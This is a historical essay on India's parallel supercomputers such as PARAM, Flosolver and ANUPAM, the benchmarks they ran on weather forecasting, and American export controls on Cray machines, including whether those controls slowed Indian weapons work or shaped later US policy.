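On 23 November 1992, when India was about to give up on the IISc Cray, the Department of Science and Technology held a meeting on future supercomputers for medium-range forecasting. Sinha and Nanjundiah (1998), in *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction*, explain that the department then invited the builders of Indian parallel computers to adapt the forecasting code to their machines. Each team was to run the same program at T80 resolution, using identical starting data from the forecasting centre. The department wanted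 to know how fast the machines were and whether they could handle a large application "with reasonable ease". The test was well designed, although U. N. Sinha, who led the Flosolver group, was one of the contestants.

CHIPPS, the telecommunications centre's machine, had done badly on an easier problem. Dash (1993), in *Modification of T21 Global Circulation Model for Implementation on Parallel-Processing System*, reported that 16 CHIPPS processors took about eight times as long as one processor of the Cray to run a ten-day T21 forecast.

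C-DAC's engineers rewrote the T80 weather model for PARAM and tuned the most demanding parts in the i860's machine instructions. *Global Spectral Medium-Range Weather Forecasting-Model on PARAM* (Purohit, 1996) describes how they checked the results against the Cray's, using the weather of 2 February 1993 as the starting point. Outlook India reported in 1998 that the model took 55 minutes on the PARAM 8600, 25 on the Cray, and 15 when the Cray was "clubbed with another Cray", which was probably just a second processor in the same cabinet. The magazine did not say how many nodes the PARAM had.

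It is also unclear what job those times were for. The magazine calls it an "80-level analysis of the day's weather", but the 80 in T80 refers to waves, and the model had 18 levels. A companion article, Outlook India's *Param Aur Hum*, says the Cray took 15 minutes to run a ten-day forecast. The times were more likely for a single day's forecast. At 25 minutes per day, a ten-day forecast would take just over four hours on one processor, close to the five hours that The Christian Science Monitor had reported for a supercomputer in 1986. The PARAM 8600 would have needed about nine hours, so part of the first day would have passed before the forecast was ready.

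PARAM may have had worse problems than speed. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on moving the program to PARAM, told Martin and Raghuram that "it did not give exact results", that adding processors did not speed it up properly, and that its performance was not stable. By then Bhasin worked for Silicon Graphics-Cray Research and was selling against his old employer. Bhatkar answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks, and produced a test result in which PARAM's running time fell sharply. Both could be right, since a program can speed up as nodes are added and still be slower than on the Cray. Purohit's validation suggests that the results were at least close. But a forecasting centre has to produce a forecast every day, so it could not have relied on a machine whose performance varied as Bhasin described.

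Some of the difficulty came from how the teams had divided up the program. *Scalability of the parallel GCM-T89 code* examines what limited T80 on parallel computers, discusses points that the earlier Indian versions had missed, and reports a new approach that used the processors significantly better. The trial results therefore depended as much on the programmers' first attempts as on the machines.

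### Flosolver at a fortieth of the price

In June 1994 Down To Earth reported that the department had asked the National Aerospace Laboratories, the renamed aeronautical laboratory that had built Flosolver, to build a standby for the Cray. Sinha said the standby would have the same computing power as the Cray and would cost 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray.

His team had not yet shown this. They had run the 50,000-line forecasting program on a four-processor Flosolver, which took longer than the Cray. Sinha expected an eight-processor version to catch up. Doubling the processors can at most halve the running time, so he could be right only if the four-processor version took no more than twice as long as the Cray. The magazine does not report how long it took.

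BARC's experience makes the prediction look reasonable for an ordinary program. Its ANUPAM used the same i860 chip and the same kind of connection between processors. With eight nodes, it sustained 52 Mflops on a standard test that solves a large set of equations, close to NCAR's average of 56 Mflops for one X-MP processor. But the Cray probably ran T80 well above that average, because forecasting suits a vector processor well.

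The Cray's price was from 1988 and Flosolver's from 1994, by which time microprocessors had become much faster and cheaper. The laboratory's figure probably also left out what it had spent on developing Flosolver since 1986. That spending had given the laboratory experience. Nanjundiah, Venkatesh and Rao (2025), in *Evolution of monsoon studies using HPC*, record that it had a climate model running on Flosolver between 1986 and 1988, before the Cray reached Delhi. Its later switch, designed for models like T80, combined the nodes' data while passing it along and so reduced the time they spent communicating.

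The forecasters did not replace the Cray with any of the machines from these early trials. In October 1996, with T80 running on PARAM, Flosolver and ANUPAM, Martin and Raghuram heard from "reliable sources" that the centre planned to buy a more advanced Cray. BARC says that the only Indian computer to both match the Cray's accuracy and finish in less time was a later ANUPAM, made from workstations with American Alpha processors. That machine took over the forecasts in December 1999. BARC was praising its own product, but its statement also implies that its earlier ANUPAM, which used i860s, had not met both criteria.

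BARC's account explains why accuracy was hard to match. Cray's programmers had written many of the routines in the machine's own assembly language, so the Indian teams had to replace these before they could divide the work. The forecast also had to come out the same on different hardware. Small rounding differences grow as a weather model runs, and a team has to show that any disagreement comes from rounding and not from a mistake in one of the new routines.

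### What forecasters lost by waiting

India was trying to buy a Cray by early 1985. If Washington had approved the sale immediately, and the remaining steps had taken two years, as they did from March 1987, the computer would have been in Delhi by the spring of 1987. Forecasters would then have had it for the monsoons of 1987 and 1988, including the great drought of 1987.

The real loss was probably smaller, because the forecasting centre did not exist until 1988 and its staff then needed time to get a global model working and to learn where it went wrong. The government might have founded the centre sooner if it had expected a Cray sooner, so the lack of a centre was not simply India's fault. But India probably could not have been producing useful ten-day forecasts by June 1987, when the drought began.

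Without a Cray, India had a poorer idea of the coming week's weather, but this did not affect the monsoon forecast that Indians followed most closely, the prediction of the whole season's rain. From 1988 the India Meteorological Department made that prediction with statistical formulas based on 16 measurements (Rajeevan 2001, *Prediction of Indian summer monsoon*). Such formulas need a good set of past records and very little computing.

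After 1989 the forecasters also had a smaller machine than they had wanted, the one-processor X-MP/14 instead of the two-processor X-MP/24. By Outlook India's timings, a second processor cut a run from 25 minutes to 15. If they had used the extra power for finer detail, they would have gained little, because the amount of work rises steeply with resolution. Doubling the computing power brings the grid points only about a fifth closer together, roughly the difference between T80 and T100. The X-MP/24 also had no more memory than the X-MP/14, so it would not have helped with a model too large to fit in memory.

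This disadvantage lasted four years at most. The Delhi machine already appears as an X-MP/216 in Dash's 1993 paper, and Patnaik's list of Indian computers gives the same model. The upgrade to two processors therefore came while the American guards were still in place.

The guards did little to hinder forecasting, which was the Cray's purpose. Dhekne, in *High Performance Computing for Weather Prediction*, describes the kind of service the Cray had made possible, as the centre ran it in 2005, when it was still using T80. Observations from balloons, ships and satellites reached the centre every half hour. Its programs checked them, combined them into a picture of the current atmosphere and ran the forecast, which went out to weather offices, airports, the armed forces and agricultural centres.

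The restrictions on the Cray mostly hurt other scientists. According to BARC, India had agreed not to let any other organisation use the machine. A ten-day forecast took four hours, which left much of the day for preparing data and for research, and the centre may not have used all of that time. Engineers elsewhere in India could have used any spare hours, but they had to find another computer.

### Who bought PARAMs

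C-DAC had 14 buyers for PARAM by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, according to Auerbach. In October 1993 Down To Earth counted 20 machines sold in India and four abroad. Russia's Institute of Computer Aided Design had bought two of the exports, each with 128 nodes, and universities in Canada and Germany had bought the others. After selling those 24 machines in about two years, C-DAC sold only six more in the next three, all in India, bringing the total to 30 by October 1996.

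The British buyer does not appear in the later counts. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*, written when C-DAC had installed 52 PARAMs, lists foreign customers in Russia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Auerbach may have included an order that fell through. A catalogue entry on Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, describes the PARAM 9000 as the first C-DAC system marketed abroad. That cannot be right if "marketed" means "sold", because the Moscow machines were older.

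Customers in India included IISc, which had waited two years for a Cray, and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's trade director, told Auerbach that Cray made "a superior product", but that Indian institutions had good reasons to choose PARAM because it was cheaper, did not require hard currency and supported the country's own technology.

The best account from a satisfied user comes from Dasgupta, a former deputy director at the Indian Space Research Organisation, in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*. His colleagues needed to turn raw signals from a European radar satellite into pictures. Each scene took eight hours on a VAX-11/780 with an added vector processor. They ruled out the forecasters' Cray because an American-appointed gatekeeper watched who came in and what they ran. They tried Flosolver and BARC's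 machine, but their processors spent too long passing data to one another. After C-DAC worked on the problem with them, an eight-node PARAM produced a scene in 40 minutes.

That was 12 times as fast, on a machine with 1/32 as many nodes as the full PARAM 8000. The VAX was a 1970s design that almost any new computer would have beaten easily, but it was the computer the space scientists had. They later based their whole system for processing these radar images on PARAM. Dasgupta describes these events as a response to the sanctions that followed India's 1998 nuclear tests, but most of them must have happened earlier, because the satellite dates from 1991 and the American guards had left the Cray by 1994.

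BARC was much less impressed. It had planned to use the supercomputers that other Indian laboratories were building, but says they still could not meet its scientists' needs after two or three years of effort. It also says that its first ANUPAM, which sustained 30 Mflops in December 1991, was about five times as fast as any other supercomputer then available in India. If so, the others managed about 6 Mflops on BARC's work, while Patnaik credits the PARAM 8000 with 100 to 200 Mflops. BARC may have tried a small PARAM, or run programs that did not suit it. The gap suggests that a user's experience could depend heavily on the program and on how much C-DAC helped to convert it.

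ANUPAM did some of the work on the Light Combat Aircraft that guards had prevented on the Cray. The designers' program for calculating airflow through the engine intakes took 30 days to produce one result on their fastest ordinary computer. In 1994 BARC adapted the program to ANUPAM, which produced a result in less than two days. The designers had the machine to themselves for two or three months and solved the problem.

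But in 1996 BARC itself was thinking of buying a Cray. H. K. Kaura, the head of its computer division, told Martin and Raghuram that BARC needed one for "high-speed jobs" that its own parallel computers could not do without modification.

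## Did the controls slow India's nuclear and missile work?

The controls left India's weapons laboratories with slower computers for several years, but the published evidence does not show that they delayed any Indian bomb or missile. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, two years before Cray delivered its first computer. It launched the Agni, its first intermediate-range missile, in 1989, before C-DAC or BARC had built a supercomputer. If the controls delayed anything, they probably delayed the more advanced weapons that followed. The American agencies behind the controls knew little about how much computing most of the work on those weapons required.

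### How much computing does a nuclear weapon need?

American scientists designed the first nuclear weapons in the 1940s with mechanical calculators, and by 1995 anyone could buy a far more powerful personal computer. Many people in Washington believed that designing a nuclear weapon took enormous computing power, but *Building on the Basics*, by Goodman and colleagues, says this "is not and never was true". According to the Stanford group, designing first-generation weapons took less than about 1,500 Mtops. Later generations took at least that much, as well as data from nuclear tests. Without the data, the group thought, even the fastest computer on the market would probably not be enough.

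Test data mattered so much because no computer of the time could calculate a nuclear explosion from basic physics alone. Designers used simplified models and refined them by comparing the results with real tests. A faster computer could run a model more often or in finer detail, but designers still needed test data to check whether the model was right.

The US Energy Department came to a similar conclusion in June 1998, after a House committee asked it to assess the risk of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 Mtops to countries such as China, India and Pakistan. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarised the study that September in *Export Controls* (1998). The department judged that a country new to nuclear weapons could probably make only rudimentary ones, for which personal computers were adequate. Beyond that stage, the value of a faster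 computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good test data. The department expected China to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned all testing.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear devices in May 1998, weeks before the department finished its study. The department concluded that data from the tests might help both countries make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops.

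The Washington Post's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998), an article from Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, presented the top of that range as a requirement, reporting that the department had found China, India and Pakistan would need about 4 billion operations per second to improve their bombs. The two readings lead to very different conclusions about the controls, because India could do the work on computers it had already built if 1,000 Mtops was enough to be useful, but would probably have had to import one if it took 4,000.

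Milhollin argued in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990) that a supercomputer allowed a country to develop better warheads with fewer tests, though he did not claim that a first bomb required one. The Energy Department had estimated that the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon took about 180 physical tests to design. By 1990 computation had reduced that to fewer than five. Milhollin thought such a saving would be crucial to a country with little money and few specialists.

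But American designers reduced the number of experiments they needed by using models they had been checking against nuclear tests for decades. Until May 1998, India had data from only one nuclear explosion, in 1974. A Cray might still have reduced the number of smaller experiments India needed, so Milhollin was partly right, but India could not have expected as large a reduction as the Americans had achieved.

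### What BARC and ANURAG had

BARC, India's main nuclear laboratory, relied on its old Norsk Data machines until 1992. BARC says sanctions always made it hard to buy "even ordinary high-speed computers". It built the first ANUPAM from standard boards, each with an Intel i860 processor, and says the work took six months. It then kept adding nodes, and in 1997 switched from boards to complete computers with the faster American Alpha processor.

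| Date | ANUPAM's computing nodes | Sustained speed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | 4 with i860 | 30 Mflops |
| August 1992 | 8 with i860 | 52 Mflops |
| November 1992 | 16 with i860 | 110 Mflops |
| November 1995 | 64 with i860 | 400 Mflops |
| July 1997 | 6 with Alpha | 1,000 Mflops |
| March 1998 | 10 with Alpha | 1,500 Mflops |

By a rough estimate, BARC waited about two years for the computing power it wanted after working out what it needed. In 1991 and 1992 its scientists thought they needed a sustained 200 Mflops. The 32-node ANUPAM that BARC completed in February 1994 should have delivered about that much, since 16 nodes gave 110 Mflops.

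The delay looks longer if we assume that, without any controls, BARC could have bought a Cray in the late 1980s. The first ANUPAM that BARC describes as equal in speed to a Cray was the 64-node version of November 1995, which it compares to a Y-MP, the successor to the X-MP. By that comparison, the controls could have delayed BARC by up to about seven years. But a Cray cost at least $10 million in scarce foreign currency, so BARC might not have got one even if Washington had allowed the sale.

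ANUPAM's speeds are in Mflops and the Energy Department's range is in Mtops, but a similar American machine allows a rough comparison. Goodman and colleagues list an Intel computer with 128 i860 processors at 3,485 Mtops. A machine with half as many processors would rate at roughly 1,700, so the 64-node ANUPAM of 1995 was probably already above the Stanford group's threshold for second-generation weapons and inside the Energy Department's range. A PARAM 8600 with 64 i860s would have had about the same rating. GAO reported that Energy Department officials believed the PARAM computers could perform at about 2,000 Mtops.

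The Crays that Washington and New Delhi had argued over would not have reached even the bottom of the range that worried the Energy Department in 1998. Goodman and colleagues put a two-processor Cray Y-MP at 958 Mtops. The Y-MP was faster than the X-MP, so the X-MP/24 that India asked for must have rated lower, and the X-MP/14 lower still. The X-MP that IISc ordered must also have rated below 958 Mtops, unless it had more than two processors.

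But that range was not a strict minimum. American designers developed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with much slower computers, and made up for it with many tests. An X-MP would have been of some use to Indian designers in 1987, when they had nothing nearly as fast.

BARC also designs reactors and does a great deal of civilian research, so ANUPAM may not have been used mainly for weapons. BARC lists work on the movement of neutrons, the behaviour of materials under pressure, the structure of proteins and cosmic gamma rays. Some of this could help a weapons designer, but BARC does not mention weapons, and the defence example it describes is the engine intake of the Light Combat Aircraft. BARC also says that ANUPAM solved problems that were vital to projects "of national importance" and could not have been solved otherwise. If so, some projects must have been delayed or relied on cruder answers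 before ANUPAM existed.

ANURAG, the defence laboratory in Hyderabad, had less success with PACE, its computer for aerodynamics. According to Patnaik, the version with 128 Motorola processors reached just over 30 Mflops on large problems, about as fast as BARC's first ANUPAM, which had four processors. ANURAG designed its own arithmetic chip, ANUCO, which more than doubled the speed of each node, to 0.75 Mflops. At that rate, 128 nodes could not exceed 96 Mflops, even if they lost no time communicating.

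ANURAG then did much better with imported parts. It bought boards with SPARC processors, an American design, from a French supplier through a company in Bangalore, and each node now ran at 4.5 Mflops. ANURAG belonged to the defence organisation that developed India's missiles. The rules barred military engineers from using the Cray in Delhi, but ANURAG could buy the parts for a parallel computer through an ordinary dealer.

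### How much computing does a missile need?

Missile designers use computers to calculate how air flows around the missile, how its fuel burns and how much the warhead heats up as it falls back through the atmosphere. American officials knew much less about how fast those computers had to be. When GAO asked the Defense Department and other agencies how particular countries would use supercomputers to develop missiles, the agencies had no information.

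Goodman and colleagues had figures for American aircraft, which involve many of the same airflow calculations as missiles. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 Mtops. The company's senior specialists thought a VAX-11/780, rated at 0.8 Mtops, would have been just good enough. Indian space scientists were using the same model to process radar images. The F-22 fighter was much more demanding, and its designers used the two-processor Y-MP. The Stanford group thought a stealthy cruise missile would take less computing than a stealth aircraft because it is much smaller. The group also pointed out that a supercomputer is of little use to a country that lacks the materials and factories to build what it designs.

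The Agni depended heavily on rockets developed by other countries. According to the Wisconsin Project, its first stage was identical to that of the American Scout, a space rocket whose design data the United States had given India in the 1960s. The second stage was derived from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, and Germany's space agency had helped with the guidance system. Engineers who start from a working rocket have less to calculate, so a shortage of computing is unlikely to have held back the first Agni, although later missiles may have needed more original design.

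The best evidence that the controls interfered with missile work is a May 1992 report that guards had turned missile engineers away from the forecasters' Cray. The engineers probably would not have asked to use it if they had had a good alternative. Auerbach, who relayed the story, did not say whether the missile work was delayed or the engineers found another computer. India had several by then, including the PARAM 8000, so any delay may have been short.

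### Did India's own computer vindicate the policy?

Milhollin told Auerbach that India's home-made supercomputer vindicated the policy, and added that being able to make a pistol does not entitle somebody to buy an assault rifle. He meant that India's machine was inferior and that denying India a better one was still worthwhile.

The comparison is fair for the best Crays but not for the one India had just given up on. Goodman and colleagues rated a sixteen-processor Cray C90 at over 21,000 Mtops, about ten times what American officials credited to PARAM. But IISc's X-MP was an outdated design by late 1992, and a PARAM 8600 probably matched or beat it on programs that suited a parallel machine.

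After India built its own supercomputer, Milhollin said that the controls had worked, but he could have said the same if India had failed. To show that the policy had achieved its aim, he needed evidence that India's weapons were worse, or came later, than they would have with a Cray, and he did not try to provide it in his remarks to Auerbach.

The Wisconsin Project had a better argument about the buyer. It called IISc a "key missile research site" and pointed out that the British government listed the institute among the organisations that procured goods for India's missile programmes. It also said IISc developed advanced propellants, guidance systems and nose cones, and had wind tunnels for testing. If that is right, some of the people entitled to use an IISc supercomputer were working on missiles, though they did not necessarily run missile calculations on it. IBM, which installed a supercomputer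 there in 1994, said it had no indication that anyone had used the machine for anything but university research. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so, and may not have been able to know.

Milhollin's critics answered that the refusal had left Washington with less control than a sale would have. Auerbach explained that India could use a home-made supercomputer in its nuclear programme without restrictions and could sell copies to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce, who had once worked on export controls for the government, called the IISc affair a "horror story" for both American business and nonproliferation.

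The critics were right about the loss of oversight. American officials could see who used the Cray in Delhi, but they had no such access to PARAM, which was built around American processors. When Energy Department officials asked to test PARAM's performance, India refused, so the officials had to estimate its speed.

Much less evidence supports the fear of resale. None of PARAM's known foreign buyers was in the countries Auerbach named. A buyer in Iraq or Libya would also have needed a lot of help from C-DAC to convert its programs, which would have made the sale harder to hide.

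Selling India a Cray would also probably not have kept its weapons laboratories from building their own machines, since the safeguards would have barred them from using it. The critics' argument is more convincing about C-DAC. If India had been able to buy Crays easily for its universities and weather forecasters, it might have spent less on PARAM, and BARC would have had one less source of transputer boards and advice.

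American agencies had the same dispute. The Commerce Department told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, because many military tasks ran well enough on machines whose export nobody could control. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the Stanford study. The Defense Department insisted that high-performance computing was essential to modern weapons. But its officials admitted that when the government relaxed the controls in 1995, nobody had assessed what military advantage particular countries might gain from the computers.

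### What would show a delay?

A convincing case for delay would need a record from inside an Indian weapons project, such as a designer's account of work that stopped for lack of computing, or a schedule that slipped and then recovered when a new machine arrived. The aircraft designers gave such an account of their engine-intake calculations, which were too slow until they got access to ANUPAM. No comparable account has appeared in the American studies of India's nuclear weapons or the Agni. Its absence is only weak evidence that no delay occurred, since India kept its weapons work secret and the Americans were guessing from outside.

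The timing of the 1998 tests suggests that the decision to test depended more on politics than on computers. In 1986 the CIA thought that India could have a device ready to test on short notice. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had declared its support for nuclear weapons while in opposition, took office at the head of a coalition in March 1998 and tested within two months. That was too little time to design a weapon, so the scientists must have had the devices ready or nearly ready. Even the Wisconsin Project attributed the tests to a shaky government that wanted support at home.

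A delay is more plausible for the hydrogen bomb. The director of the CIA told Congress in May 1989 that India appeared to be working on one. Nine years later, India announced that one of the devices it exploded in 1998 was thermonuclear, but foreign seismologists doubted that the explosion was as powerful as India claimed. A lack of computing power could explain both the nine-year gap and a weaker explosion, but a lack of test data or a government that had not yet asked for a finished weapon could explain them equally well.

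Some American opponents of proliferation had worried that supercomputers would make tests unnecessary. According to Johnston, Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. India did set off explosions, and it would have needed to even with an X-MP. By the Energy Department's reasoning, India could not have relied on simulation until it had more test data, however fast its computers were, so the controls did not force it to test in the open by denying it the means to simulate.

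The same reasoning implies that Washington was strictest with India when computers mattered least to Indian weapons designers. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, when American officials were arguing over the X-MPs, the designers had data only from the 1974 test. By the time the May 1998 tests gave them new data, BARC's latest ANUPAM was sustaining 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second, and IISc had an IBM computer that could do 5.8 billion operations per second.

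## Did PARAM change American export policy?

PARAM probably had very little effect on American export policy. Indian accounts often say that it forced Washington to relax its controls, and the dates make this believable, since C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in 1991 and Washington began raising its limits in 1994. But American officials raised the limits for most of the world, mainly because American companies were mass-producing, and wanted to export, small computers that were as fast as older supercomputers. Pakistan, which is not known to have built a supercomputer, got the same limits as India.

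### From 195 to 1,500 Mtops

In June 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to require safeguards on computers of 195 Mtops or more. Workstations, powerful desktop computers used by engineers, soon began to exceed this limit. According to Goodman and colleagues, workstation makers found that the rules now treated them as supercomputer companies and subjected them to costly security requirements. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian workstation maker, where an employee challenged him to raise the limits because the company was building machines that exceeded them.

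That September a government committee on promoting exports proposed a new limit of 2,000 Mtops, but the United States first had to renegotiate its agreement with Japan. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report for the US Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. The United States adopted that limit in February 1994.

The new limit of 1,500 Mtops was about level with the peak speed of the PARAM 8600, India's best-known computer. Goodman and colleagues give that peak as 1.5 Gflops, and Mtops are roughly comparable to Mflops. The match is almost certainly a coincidence, because the Americans had asked for 2,000 and got 1,500 only after Japan objected. When Goodman and colleagues explain why the policy changed in these years, they mention complaints from manufacturers, competition from Japan and the speed of technical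 progress, but not India.

The new limit did help Indian buyers. The computer that IBM installed at IISc in 1994 could do 1.4 billion operations per second. If that is roughly 1,400 Mtops, the machine was about seven times the old limit and just under the new one.

### The Stanford study's three premises

The Clinton administration began another review in February 1995, and the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues as part of it. The researchers had about three months. They argued that controls on supercomputers made sense only if three premises held. The first was that some problems of great importance to national security required a very fast computer to solve properly. The second was that some countries of concern had the scientists and armed forces to use the answers. The third was that the computers had features, such as their size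 or their dependence on the manufacturer, that let governments keep track of them.

The Stanford group used these premises to work out a range in which the government could sensibly set its limit. The top of the range depended on how much computing power military work required. Several uses, such as developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, took at least 7,000 Mtops, and others, including military weather forecasting, took 10,000 or more. A limit above those levels would let other countries buy computers powerful enough for that work.

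The lower bound of the range was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer control. The group did not think there was a sharp line between controllable and uncontrollable machines. A computer was harder to control if it was small and cheap, if the manufacturer had sold it in large numbers through dealers, or if the owner could make it faster without the manufacturer's help. It also became harder to control with age, as the first owners sold their machines second-hand.

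Silicon Graphics' servers had nearly all these features. In March 1994 one model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could order the two-processor version, which was under the limit, and add processors later. Several thousand of the company's Challenge servers were in use by 1995, many sold through other firms. The company was confident it knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each contained.

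Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. On that basis they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They therefore considered the existing limit of 1,500 far too low, and thought that trying to enforce it would burden American companies and make the controls look foolish.

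### Where the Indian machines came in

Under the Stanford method, Indian computers could influence the limit. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that Washington could not deny a country a computer that the country could already make. They therefore set the lower bound at the speed of the best uncontrollable Western computer or the best computer available in a country of concern, whichever was faster. They examined machines from India, Russia and China.

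They credited India with introducing "the first supercomputer developed in a third-world country", the PARAM 8600, in 1992. Its peak of 1.5 Gflops was for a 64-processor version, probably the 16-node machine, counting its 64 transputers. They also reported that C-DAC had installed more than 30 PARAMs, in India and five other countries. They said India decided to build its own supercomputers because foreign ones were expensive and came with conditions.

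PARAM was too slow to affect the Stanford group's lower bound in 1995. The Western machines that set the bound were rated at about 4,200 Mtops, nearly three times the PARAM 8600's peak in Mflops.

Chinese and Russian computers did not change American export policy either. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its official tests in 1992, reached 400 Mflops. The fastest wholly Russian computer to pass its tests had a peak of about 2 Gflops, but its makers built only four and then ran out of paying customers. Engineers in India, China and Russia were increasingly using Western chips, so their computers usually improved months or years after Western ones did.

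PARAM might have mattered more a few years earlier. Goodman and colleagues noted that computers from outside the West had once been faster than the Western computers whose export could not be controlled. Then American workstation makers began putting many processors in one machine, and within three years these Western computers were about a hundred times faster. In 1991 or 1992, someone applying the Stanford method could have used the PARAM 8000 to argue that 195 Mtops was too low. But by the time the government paid for such an analysis, Silicon Graphics computers were a much better example.

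C-DAC did offer a larger machine. A 1996 survey entry, *The C-DAC PARAM 9000/SS*, lists versions with 4 to 200 processors and a maximum peak of 12 Gflops. By that figure, C-DAC could already build a computer well above the lower bound. But Goodman and colleagues had warned against confusing what a manufacturer offered with what customers had installed, for American machines as well. The latest PARAM that Indian journalists described in October 1996 had a peak of 2 Gflops, which would take only 34 of those processors.

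PARAM was more useful to critics of the controls as an example of how a country with no advanced chip industry could build a fast computer from parts that anyone could buy. Goodman and colleagues drew that lesson from it, but the parts mattered more to their argument than the Indian machine. The same processors went into thousands of American computers that were easier to use and harder to trace than a PARAM, whose buyers usually needed C-DAC's help.

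### The four tiers of 1996

Clinton announced new export rules in October 1995, which took effect in January 1996. According to a Georgia Tech catalogue entry, Goodman and colleagues' study became much of the basis for the rules. They sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies were in Tier 1 and needed no licence. Tier 2, which included South America and much of Asia, needed one only for computers above 10,000 Mtops. India was in Tier 3 with Pakistan, China and Russia. Exports to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were essentially banned.

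For Tier 3, the limit depended on the buyer. An American company could sell a civilian user in India a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence. If the buyer was military, or did work related to nuclear weapons or missiles, the company needed a licence for anything above 2,000. The higher limit was far above the rating of any PARAM then in use and seven times that of a two-processor Cray Y-MP, the successor to the model that Washington had withheld from IISc for two years.

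The best evidence against PARAM's influence is how officials assigned countries to tiers. A second GAO report of September 1998 lists the six criteria they used: a country's weapons programmes, its membership of nonproliferation agreements, its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions against it, and its record with earlier licences. None of these concerned whether a country could build its own supercomputer. Brazil had no machine like PARAM, yet Brazilian buyers could get faster American computers without a licence than Indian buyers could.

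Officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops as the limit for military users, although the Stanford group had said that anything below 4,000 was already uncontrollable. Energy Department officials later credited PARAM with a speed of about 2,000 Mtops, but nothing suggests that the limit was based on PARAM. The new rules let most countries buy computers of up to 2,000 Mtops without a licence, so officials may have applied the same limit to weapons laboratories.

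GAO also thought the Stanford study was weak, and found no empirical evidence for its claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had said, for example, that tracking these computers would cost too much, but had not estimated the cost. They had also been unable to find out how countries of concern used supercomputers for military work, which was part of their assignment, but the administration relaxed the controls anyway.

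Because the evidence for PARAM's influence is weak, industry pressure looks more important. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government usually put off reviewing its limits until "a great deal of contentious pressure builds up from industry". The new rules gave companies much of what they wanted. The government issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year but only 42 in 1997. In return, companies had to check their customers themselves. That could be difficult at a place like IISc, where civilian scientists and missile researchers might use the same machine.

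### Did American companies lose sales to PARAM?

American export law had a test for whether a foreign product made a control pointless. Under the Export Administration Act, a product had "foreign availability" if a controlled country could get it from outside the United States without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. If PARAM had passed this test, American companies would have had a powerful argument for looser controls.

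In 1998 GAO concluded that PARAM did not meet the test for foreign availability. It judged that India, whose PARAM ran at about 2,000 Mtops, lagged well behind the United States, Japan and Europe, as did China and Russia. All three, it said, made computers in small numbers and of lower quality. GAO also noted that PARAM depended on American microprocessors. American exporters told GAO that they had not lost any sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign competitors.

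That answer deserves considerable weight because it went against the exporters' interests. Companies that wanted looser controls had good reason to say they were losing customers to C-DAC.

Cray's trade director, Lisa Kjaer, complained in 1993 that Washington had created a competitor for her company. She had some grounds, since IISc had become a PARAM customer, but Cray lost the institute's order because of the American government's delay. In 1998 GAO was asking about computers of 2,000 to 7,000 Mtops, and the PARAMs it knew of barely reached the bottom of that range. C-DAC may therefore have competed with Cray for a few Indian customers in the early 1990s without later taking any from American companies. Some PARAM buyers could not have afforded a Cray anyway.

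American officials disagreed on whether the foreign availability test still made sense. The Commerce Department called foreign availability a Cold War concept that was too narrow for global markets. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and their parts. PARAM fits that description, since C-DAC had built the 8600 around an Intel chip. To stop India from making supercomputers, Washington would have had to control such chips, which American companies were selling all over the world.

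### American sellers return

By October 1996, Silicon Graphics, which had joined forces with Cray Research, was offering Crays to Indian buyers. Its business development manager, Pradeep Marwaha, told Martin and Raghuram that the company saw a potential market in India and that the American government had relaxed its embargoes. He did not mention PARAM as a reason for the change.

Vijay Bhatkar, who still directed C-DAC, thought the Americans had another motive. "They don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here," he said. He believed Washington had first tried to deny India supercomputers and was now selling them to stop it from building its own. He asked why India should open such a small and risky market to foreign companies when other countries protected their own manufacturers.

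No known American document supports Bhatkar's claim about motive. The rules do not fit it well either, since they opened the Chinese and Russian markets on the same terms as the Indian one, and Silicon Graphics had ordinary commercial reasons to want more customers. But Bhatkar had good reason to worry about the rules' effect. C-DAC had already lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics and was planning to turn itself into a company to compete better.

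Goodman and colleagues had predicted much the same outcome a year earlier. Countries such as India had built parallel computers cheaply because their engineers' salaries were low. Goodman and colleagues expected competition among Western manufacturers to cut prices until such projects no longer made financial sense, though governments might still pay for them so that their engineers could learn. They presented this as a side effect of the market for small and mid-sized parallel computers, which was growing by over 40 per cent a year, not as a goal for Washington.

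Indian machines may still have influenced what American companies charged. According to the summary of a paper published by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, in the volume by Szymanski and colleagues, PARAM and its Indian rivals had "brought down the cost" of equivalent foreign machines in India. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that PARAM changed American policy, since a foreign seller had to offer something better than a PARAM for the money. But it is hard to test because computer prices were falling everywhere.

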